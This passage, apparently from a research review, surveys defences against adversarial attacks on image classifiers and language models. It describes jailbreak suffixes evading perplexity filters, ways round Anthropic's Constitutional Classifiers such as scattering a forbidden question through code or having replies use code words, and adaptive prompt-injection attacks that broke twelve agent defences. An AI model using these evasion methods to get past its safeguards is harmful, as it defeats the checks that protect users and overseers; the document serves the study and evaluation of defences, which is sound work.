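The theorem also works in reverse, turning a classifier robust at ε/2 into a slow detector robust at ε. Allowing a model to reject inputs therefore roughly doubles the perturbation size it can withstand, which is useful but does not solve the problem. Both results require a fixed limit on the distance between the original and altered inputs. Text has no such limit, so the theorem gives little guidance about detectors for language models.

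### Perplexity filters

The simplest outlier score for text is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a passage. For a passage of n tokens x₁ to xₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log P(xₜ | earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Suffixes found by the search method GCG often look like gibberish, and their perplexity is commonly above 1,000.

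Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short suffix. Suppose a request of 100 tokens has a perplexity of 20 and the attacker appends 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000. The whole prompt then has a perplexity of only about 50. A windowed filter, which scores ten tokens at a time, would measure the full 5,000.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) found that both kinds of perplexity filter caught practically every GCG suffix. The filters also flagged 6% and 9% of ordinary prompts, which is far too many if every flagged prompt is blocked. When Jain and colleagues made the search favour low perplexity, about 20% of suffixes got past the windowed filter, but favouring it more strongly made the attack useless. They concluded that detection might work better for text than it had for images, at least until attackers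 had better search methods.

That advantage didn't last long. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports suffixes optimised against the filter that had much lower perplexity than natural prompts, so changing the threshold would not have stopped them.

Many attackers don't need to optimise anything, because a jailbreak written in fluent prose already has ordinary perplexity. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 such prompts, mostly role-play and invented scenarios, and ran them against six language models. A perplexity filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds.

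A perplexity filter is still worth having for the attacks it catches. Tehabsim and colleagues tested twelve kinds of jailbreak, one of which used a strange-looking suffix. At a threshold set for 1% false alarms, a windowed filter caught every example of the suffix attack on three of the four language models, while the four internal detectors caught at most 0.2% on those models. Over all twelve kinds, however, the filter caught no more than 17%.

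### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A defender who has examples of attacks can train a classifier to recognise them, instead of only describing what is normal. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this at Anthropic to stop its chatbot Claude from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and forbidden. A language model used the list to generate many harmless and harmful conversations, and automatic tools translated them, reworded them and added known jailbreaks. The researchers then trained one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the reply as Claude writes it, so the system can stop halfway through an answer.

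Researchers invited 405 people to break a prototype defence, with rewards of up to $15,000. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to use.

A later version was practical. On automated tests about chemical weapons, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, with a larger increase on questions about chemistry, and required 23.7% more computing. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the earlier version but not this one, so the two sets of results do not describe a single system.

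Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways round this kind of system. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a long document, such as computer code, and have Claude reassemble it. The attacker could also have Claude reply in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, which look innocent to a classifier that sees only the reply.

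Their first remedy was an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the reply together with the input, but it needed 50% more computing. They then added a first check that needs much less computing, a linear probe that computes a weighted sum of the activations Claude already produces as it writes. The probe runs on every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the final score combines the results of both. The probe's alarms lead only to a second check, so the system can tolerate many false ones, which makes it a good answer to the base-rate problem.

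| System | Computing (previous generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious jailbreak here is one that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The savings in computing are large and convincing. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving relative to the exchange classifier, but the saving over the previous generation is about 29-fold.

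The gain in robustness is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, attackers would have found on average about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and rewards also changed during the project. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours. Nobody in the programme had found one for the two-classifier system either, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

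A refusal rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals per million requests. If only 10 in a million requests were attacks, at least 98% of those refusals would be of harmless requests. Anthropic may reasonably accept this when the alternative is helping with a weapon, but a shop running a customer-service assistant might not.

### Detectors against ordinary and determined attackers

New detectors for language models still use the older scores. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies Mahalanobis distance to a model's internal features. The distance clearly separated prompts made with JB-GCG, an attack introduced in the same paper, from ordinary harmless and harmful prompts. The paper reports that the detector also works well on other kinds of jailbreak. These results are encouraging, but they come from the paper that proposed the detector, and the image detectors of 2017 also looked good until outsiders attacked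 them.

Retraining a detector on the attacks that beat it can reduce missed attacks but increase false alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tried this with WARD-2B, a detector that protects web-browsing agents from instructions hidden in pop-ups. On one agent, the share of successful attacks fell from 91.5% to 0%, but false alarms on similar pop-ups with harmless notices rose from 1.1% to 38.9%. The detector had apparently learned to react to pop-ups more than to hidden instructions.

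The case for detectors is much stronger against attackers who don't adapt. A perplexity filter will usually stop someone who pastes in a suffix from the internet, and even the random-neuron detector of 2017 caught 95% of strong attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know about it. A model's owner can also add a detector to a model already in use, and update the detector without retraining the model. Jain and colleagues suggest using alerts to decide which prompts need further checks and which users may be malicious, so that a false alarm doesn't immediately block an answer.

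An attacker without access to a model's gradients often has to send long series of nearly identical inputs to find one that succeeds. A *stateful* detector keeps a record of recent inputs and flags such series, even if each input looks normal by itself. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that OARS, an attack designed to evade stateful detectors, succeeded against the paper's detector only by adding substantial noise to the images. However, an attacker who can prepare the attack on a substitute model needs few queries, which makes the attack hard for a stateful detector to catch.

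Evading a detector may also make a successful attack less useful. Cunningham and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions using two jailbreaks that split up the request and disguise the reply. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49.0% with the other. Either drop would seriously handicap an attacker who needs many correct steps in a row, though the difference between the two suggests that better disguises exist.

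## Testing a defence against an adaptive attacker

Many of the defences described so far looked strong until somebody attacked them knowing how they worked. Random testing is no substitute for such an attack. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has only a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, whereas an attacker searches for the failure directly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, collected the mistakes that had led researchers to overrate their own defences and turned them into a checklist. Combined with later work, it suggests testing in this order:

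1. State what the defence should achieve, and against whom.
2. Run a standard set of attacks, such as AutoAttack, to catch common failures.
3. Design an attack on the complete system, including any cleaning step or detector.
4. Look for results that would make no sense if the attacks were working, and repair the attacks.
5. Publish the code and the trained model so that other people can attack them.

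### Stating a claim that an attack could refute

A claim that a classifier is robust can be tested only if it specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change, and how accurate the classifier must remain. For example, a tester can check whether a classifier gets at least 60% of CIFAR-10 test images right when an attacker who knows its parameters changes each pixel value by up to 8/255. Only an attack within those limits can refute the claim, though one that uses larger changes may still show that the classifier is of little practical use.

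The defender may keep some information secret from the attacker, as cryptographers do with keys. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks, and that the attacker cannot work it out from the model's outputs. Random noise generated anew for each input meets both conditions. A fixed secret vector added to the model's outputs fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

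Some claims look doubtful before anyone runs an attack. One defence reportedly kept over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker could change any 55 pixels, but other researchers had already shown that changing 25 pixels can make people read a different digit. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues therefore doubted the result and attacked the defence themselves in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They fooled it by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

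### The four attacks in AutoAttack

PGD, the usual attack on image classifiers, works badly if the tester chooses the wrong step size or the wrong loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed these choices. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, and counts an image as a failure of the defence if any of the four fools the classifier:

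- *Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss* is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget, which are long enough to cross the whole permitted region. At set checkpoints it halves the step if progress has slowed, and returns to the best image found so far.
- *APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss* searches in the same way with a different loss, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
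- *Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB)* looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It also aims at nine classes.
- *Square Attack* uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, judging by the model's output scores. It may query the model 5,000 times per image.

The DLR loss deals with a common form of gradient masking. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. Converting the scores to probabilities gives the correct class 98%, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is usable. If a defence multiplies every score by 100, the classifier's answers stay the same, but the probability of the runner-up falls to about e⁻⁴⁰⁰. A computer rounds that to zero, and the gradient vanishes. The basic form of the DLR loss is

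DLR = −(correct class's score − best wrong class's score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

This equals −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication, so the gradient survives.

Tramèr and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 defence whose top score was typically near 0 and whose other scores were near −200. When Croce and Hein attacked a model that used this defence, its accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under APGD with DLR.

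Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. The exception differed by only 0.03 points, and its designers had restarted their attack 180 times. None of the four attacks in AutoAttack was reliable on every model. Compared with the best of the four, Square Attack overestimated one model's accuracy by 70 points and FAB overestimated another's by 59. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

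### Attacking every part at once

AutoAttack targets a classifier that always gives an answer, so a tester cannot apply it directly to a defence that rejects suspicious inputs. The tester has to write an attack that targets every part of the system, using BPDA to approximate the gradient of steps that have no useful one and EOT to average over random steps.

An attacker can fool a classifier and a detector together by adding the detector's score to the attack's objective, as Carlini and Wagner did in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues often used a simpler method. They picked a clean image from another class and altered the attacked image until the network's internal values for the two images matched. Any detector that relies on those values should then classify the attacked image as normal.

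Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's scores change. Ordinary attacks are easy to detect this way. PGD produces images on which the classifier is unusually confident, so its scores drop sharply when noise is added. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change stop just past the boundary between two classes, where a little noise changes the predicted class. The detector's designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. It caught 17% when Tramèr and colleagues matched the scores of a clean image, and none when they also averaged over the noise.

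The attack's objective also has to match the attacker's goal. In another defence, a classifier chooses a class and a detector for that class accepts or rejects the image. Its designers attacked it by fooling the classifier and then raising the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. That detector could belong to a different class from the one the classifier had chosen, so the attack could waste part of its budget. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time, fooling both the classifier and that class's detector. At a 5% false-alarm rate, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. They had initially expected this defence to hold because its designers seemed to have done everything right.

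### Results that should make a tester suspicious

The signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues describe, such as a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one, also suggest that an attack needs repair. Carlini and colleagues built their checklist partly from such comparisons.

The defence k-Winners-Take-All is a clear example of a black-box attack outperforming gradient-based ones. In each layer of the network, it keeps the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the classifier's scores change abruptly and the gradient is useless beyond a minute distance. In Croce and Hein's test, two gradient-based attacks reduced the model's accuracy from 79.3% to 40.0% and 32.3%, and a third, FAB, did not fool it on a single image. Square Attack, which is black-box, reduced it to 20.4%. Tramèr and colleagues attacked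 another network with the same defence, averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each step. The network's reported accuracy of 50.0% fell to 0.16%.

An attacker with an unlimited budget should always succeed, because they can replace the image with one from another class. A change of half the brightness range is already enough to turn any image grey, so it should reduce accuracy to guessing. One defence that combined several classifiers reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy at that budget on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives about 10%. Its designers presented the result as evidence against gradient masking, since accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew. Tramèr and colleagues traced the remaining accuracy to a series of logarithms and similar operations in the code that made the gradients numerically unstable. When they removed the unnecessary operations and used a more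 suitable loss and several restarts, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step, and if it doesn't, something is wrong. The tester should then keep doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising, because an attack that still improves with more steps is too short. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks at 8/255 usually need up to 100 or 1,000 steps to level off, and black-box attacks may need over 100,000 queries.

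Tramèr and colleagues applied this to another group of classifiers, which its designers had trained to disagree with one another and attacked with ten steps. They changed the attack one part at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original attack, ten steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
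| The different attack, repeated | 0% |

Going beyond 250 steps made no difference, so a tester who checked only the number of steps would have stopped at 10%. The different attack started from badly distorted images that already fooled the classifiers and moved them back towards the originals. When an attack levels off, it has reached its own limit, but another kind of attack may still do better.

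Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying any new attack on a defence already known to fail. If the attack doesn't work there either, its failure against the new defence is not evidence that the new defence works. If a defence is randomised, the tester can fix the random choices, check that the attack succeeds, and then gradually restore the randomness. Carlini and colleagues warn against using the list as a pass-or-fail test, because a useless defence could satisfy every item, while adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues did it, one of the strongest defences known, does not.

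### Leaderboard scores under fitted attacks

RobustBench publishes two robust accuracies for each model, one from AutoAttack and one from the strongest attack its maintainers know of. Most of the large gaps between the two occur in defences that add an unusual component to an ordinary network. The last column of the table gives the best known accuracy of the underlying network without that component.

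| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Underlying network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the record model | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, added to a 2023 model | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural differential equation, added to a 2021 model | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |

MeanSparse removes small variations in the network's internal features, which interferes with gradients. Running APGD with BPDA applied to that step produced the lower scores. The third defence passes the features through a differential equation designed to damp small disturbances. Attackers got round it by also making adversarial examples on the underlying network and transferring them to the defended one. For k-Winners-Take-All, they repeated Square Attack 30 times and added one restart of APGD.

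In the first three rows, MeanSparse appeared to add between 1.0 and 4.7 points under AutoAttack. That gain disappeared under the fitted attack, which left the model slightly worse than the network it was built on. The 0.6-point loss in the first row is too small to show that MeanSparse does harm, particularly as the underlying network may not have faced an equally specialised attack.

The two scores are within 0.2 points of each other for 93 of the 98 robust models on the leaderboard. Many of these are ordinary networks with adversarial training, which AutoAttack is well suited to testing. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores also match whenever nobody has submitted a better attack.

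### Thirteen defences that had passed their designers' tests

By 2020, researchers had largely accepted that they should test defences against adaptive attackers. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the tests had become good enough, they chose thirteen defences, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading conferences. They broke or substantially weakened all thirteen, including the ones described above. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

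Many of the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had built attacks so complicated that they didn't work properly. One detector used two checks. It rejected an image as too close to a class boundary if noise changed the classifier's answer, and as too far from one if changing the answer took too many attack steps. Its designers attacked it using a sum of four objectives, which were very hard to satisfy together. Tramèr and colleagues made an adversarial image on which the classifier was very confident, then used binary search to move it back towards the original until it passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

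Several of the defences made adversarially trained networks less robust. ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers reported about 50% robust accuracy with adversarial training, but an attack that averaged over 40 random choices reduced this to 32%. With adversarial training alone, the same network keeps over 40%. The attack used in training was probably too weak, as with the pixel encoding that Athalye and colleagues tested. Mixup Inference, which blends each input with other images, helped only slightly. Its accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the network without it.

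AutoAttack's designers had tested it on four of the same thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues completely broke two of these that AutoAttack had only partly broken. They argue that no fixed attack can show that a defence is robust, because for any attack somebody can build a non-robust defence that stops it. They therefore asked other researchers not to copy their attacks as templates.

### Twelve defences for language models

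Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that research on language models largely repeated the earlier mistakes. Most designers had tested their defences against fixed collections of old attacks or general-purpose search methods that were not adapted to the defence. The researchers adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences, using reinforcement learning, gradients, human attackers or a search in which a language model repeatedly revised its attempts.

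Nasr and colleagues tested the eight defences for agents on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against seven of them. The pre-written attack, a standard one that comes with the benchmark, never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, pre-written attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
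|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Marking the outside text (Spotlighting) | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request afterwards | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 71% |

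The eighth is Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to ignore instructions in data. Its designers reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% when they repeated the pre-written test, but their adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Adding text marking to Meta-SecAlign lowered the pre-written attack's success rate to 1%, but the adaptive search still succeeded 99% of the time.

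The other four defences did no better. Attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against a safety prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks. They succeeded in every case tried against StruQ and against Circuit Breakers, a training method also meant to prevent jailbreaks. Data Sentinel, which checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret word, failed every time. The attacker could make the model do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

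These rates come from different benchmarks with different definitions of success, so they can't be used to rank all twelve defences. The attacker also had up to 800 attempts per scenario in the search, feedback on what the agent did, and the detectors' confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues defend these generous conditions on the ground that a defence which fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors isn't secure. Successful attacks usually needed far fewer attempts, with a median of 14 against text marking on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46 against PIGuard. Somebody who sends a single email to a stranger's assistant gets no such feedback, but may be able to practise the attack on their own account with the same product.

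In Nasr and colleagues' tests, marking the text reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, which is too large a drop to put down to chance in 80 scenarios. This suggests that prompt-based defences can add some robustness, contrary to the paper's conclusion. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also raise the success rates against this model, which is plausible, but they did not test it. PIGuard was relatively strong, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without.

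People were also effective attackers in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans because it sets the best result from a crowd against a single run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one did better than the search, succeeding on 75%, and the other two did worse.

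Most individual attempts failed, and some defences made failure more likely. With MELON, 0.4% of submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. But with PromptGuard, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. A detector is unlikely to help an attacker, so some of these gaps are probably due to differences in who attempted each challenge and how hard they tried.

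### Letting machines design the attacks

Fitting an attack to each defence takes expert time, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses an algorithm to select the set of attacks, whereas Croce and Hein had selected theirs by hand. The algorithm can still only combine known attacks. A language-model agent can in principle read a defence's code, find its weak point and write a new attack.

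*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents can break defences. It contains 51 defences for image classifiers, taken from real research code, and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must return versions of the images altered by no more than a stated amount. It breaks a defence if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

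| Attacker | Real defences broken | Simplified defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

The simplified defences use ideas from the same literature, so much of the gap must come from the difficulty of working with research code. In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) recorded where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model on real defences, got 31 of the 51 to run on an image in the required form and obtained gradients from 22. It carried out a one-step attack on 13 and a full attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have. A defence may therefore have survived only because its code was hard to run.

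The scores may also overstate the agents' ability, because some of the defences already had published attacks that could have been in a model's training data. But giving the agents the attack paper barely improved their results, so this probably made little difference.

The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025. Agents have since designed attacks stronger than published ones. Thorough adaptive tests are therefore becoming easier for defenders and attackers to obtain.

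### What a failed attack proves

One successful attack within the threat model refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed attack shows only that this attack, with these settings and this much computation, did not find an adversarial example. Nasr and colleagues write that an experiment can at most fail to prove that a defence is broken. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

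Some failed attacks are still much better evidence than others. After reducing the robust accuracy of the defence with one detector per class, Tramèr and colleagues gave several reasons for thinking the lower figure was close to the truth. The defence was simple and contained nothing likely to mask gradients. The attack was also simple, which left less room for mistakes. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point. A failed attack is good reason to raise one's confidence in a defence if the attacker designed it for that defence, showed that it works elsewhere and ran it until its results levelled off, but a failed attack by someone who didn't know about the defence adds very little.

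A mathematical proof can supply the missing lower bound. One classifier of handwritten digits had 96.38% robust accuracy in its designers' tests, against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Croce and Hein reduced this to 93.96% with AutoAttack, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%. The true figure for that test set therefore lies in the 0.64-point range between the guarantee and the AutoAttack result, whatever attacks are developed later.

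Such narrow ranges are rare on harder tasks, where the classifiers that researchers can verify tend to be much less accurate. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, but classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. The proofs also cover only the images that somebody has checked. As Carlini and colleagues point out, they don't guarantee anything about the next image the classifier sees.

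## What observational data cannot show, and whether causal methods do better

Some researchers think that many defences fail for the same underlying reason. The defences learn from *observational data*, which are records of things as they occurred, while an attacker deliberately changes things. The argument has three premises:

1. The defences learn associations from records, such as which words tend to appear in spam.
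2. An attacker intervenes on the inputs, for example by adding words to an email.
3. Associations alone do not determine what happens under an intervention.

If all three claims are true, accuracy on recorded data is a poor guide to accuracy under attack, and more data of the same kind will not help. The proposed remedy is to build defences on causal models, which describe what causes what.

### Two causal models behind the same records

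The third premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts questions into three levels. Records are enough to answer questions about association, such as how often emails containing the word "invoice" are spam. Questions about intervention ask what would happen if somebody inserted the word. Counterfactual questions ask about a particular case, such as whether this email would have got through without the word. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that for almost all causal models, the answers at one level do not determine the answers at the next.

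Suppose a security company has records of 1,000 files, some of which contain a certain piece of code:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the code | 450 | 50 |
| Does not contain it | 50 | 450 |

A detector that flags every file with the code is right 90% of the time. Two causal models could explain these records. In one, the code is a leftover from a toolkit that malware writers like, so being harmful makes a file more likely to contain it. In the other, the code itself usually does the damage.

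Suppose somebody deletes the code from all 1,000 files, so that the detector passes everything. If the code was a leftover, 500 files are still harmful and the detector's accuracy falls to 50%. If the code did the damage, only 10% of the files are now harmful, the same share as among files that never contained it, and the accuracy stays at 90%. Deleting the code from a few harmful files and running them safely would distinguish the two models, but collecting a million more records with the same proportions would not.

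The third premise is therefore correct, but it matters less for attacks on images than it might seem. The threat model includes the assumption that a small perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, so the defender does not have to infer this from data. The defender can also run the classifier on any altered image and check the output. The defender's main uncertainty is which alterations the attacker will choose.

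### Which defences the critique fits

The critique fits outlier detection best. A detector learns what normal inputs look like, but the defender cannot infer from this what an input will do to the model. Attackers exploit this by making harmful data look ordinary. The same limitation applies to rules that discard training examples far from their class centre, and to diffusion purifiers, which learn what clean images look like.

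Reject On Negative Impact, the defence that Nelson and colleagues built for spam filters, goes beyond observational data by training the filter with and without a new email, which is an experiment on the email's effect. Adversarial training also intervenes, because the model learns from images that the developer has altered on purpose. StruQ likewise trains language models on planted instructions. These interventions cover only a chosen set, such as changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and protection is weaker outside it. Randomised smoothing and voting among separately trained models are also limited to a stated set of changes, but their guarantees hold for any attack within that set.

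The critique is therefore too broad as a general explanation. Much of the trouble with adversarial training comes from choosing the wrong interventions or searching through them badly, and a causal method also has to choose interventions.

### Useful patterns that people do not see

Experiments on image classifiers give the first premise its strongest support. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that classifiers rely on patterns that do predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its mean across images is zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is *robust* if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each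 image. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robust.

To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, they built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a new class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one on the list.
3. Alter the image slightly, by an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, so that the classifier assigns it to the new class.
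4. Label the altered image with the new class.
5. Train a new classifier on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

They repeated this on a simplified ImageNet, with animals sorted into nine broad groups and a larger budget.

| Training images and labels | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
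| Altered, with labels moved by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. Under the fixed rule, a classifier that learned from the visible content would label every ordinary test image as the next class and get almost none right. The new classifier got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for unaltered photographs. It did about as well on a separately collected test set.

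Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the experiment with an adversarially trained network in steps 1 and 3. The new classifier labelled only 5.8% of images correctly, but its answers matched the fixed rule's wrong labels 65.5% of the time. The perturbations no longer carried much information about the new class, so the classifier learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

In a second experiment they tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's last-layer features matched those of the original. A classifier trained normally on these new images had 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy against perturbations of ℓ2 length 0.25. On the original images, normal training gave 4.5% robust accuracy and adversarial training gave 82.5%. Changing the data therefore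 recovered a good part, but far from all, of the robustness that adversarial training provides.

These results led to a public exchange in the journal *Distill*. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), initially sceptical researchers ended up replicating and extending the findings.

The experiments do not establish that such patterns are spurious, as causal writers often call them. The patterns help with new photographs, so they are not accidents of one training set, and they may reflect real properties of the objects. The definition of non-robust depends on the attacker's budget and involves no causal graph. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed some that do not use these features and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful.

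### The superposition account

A newer explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and activating one feature slightly activates others. This does little harm on natural inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the target by 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25.

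Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so the effect ran in both directions.

In ResNet18, an image classifier, the researchers could test the effect of adversarial training on superposition but not the reverse, because nobody has a way to vary superposition directly in a real network. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into separate features, reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately. This suggests less superposition, but only indirectly. Images attacked with PGD activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean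 images did.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task where they could calculate the correct class after any change to the input. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, the attacks worked and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between features. The experiment also suggests why attacks transfer between models. Strong correlations in the data led separately trained networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% for uncorrelated data.

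Every input value in that task is real evidence for its class, so superposition can cause vulnerability even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and say their account complements the earlier one. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the main cause. They reinterpret the relabelling experiment, proposing that the perturbations carry overlapping combinations of useful features. This is possible, but their experiments do not test it.

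Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the two accounts. He gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones. This result is partly built into the design, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and the attacker's budget was several times the largest value a weak feature could take.

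If superposition is an important cause of adversarial vulnerability, knowing how photographs are produced will not be enough to make a classifier robust. A network could use only features that people would accept as causes of the label and still be vulnerable because it stores them in overlapping directions.

### Looking for relations that stay the same

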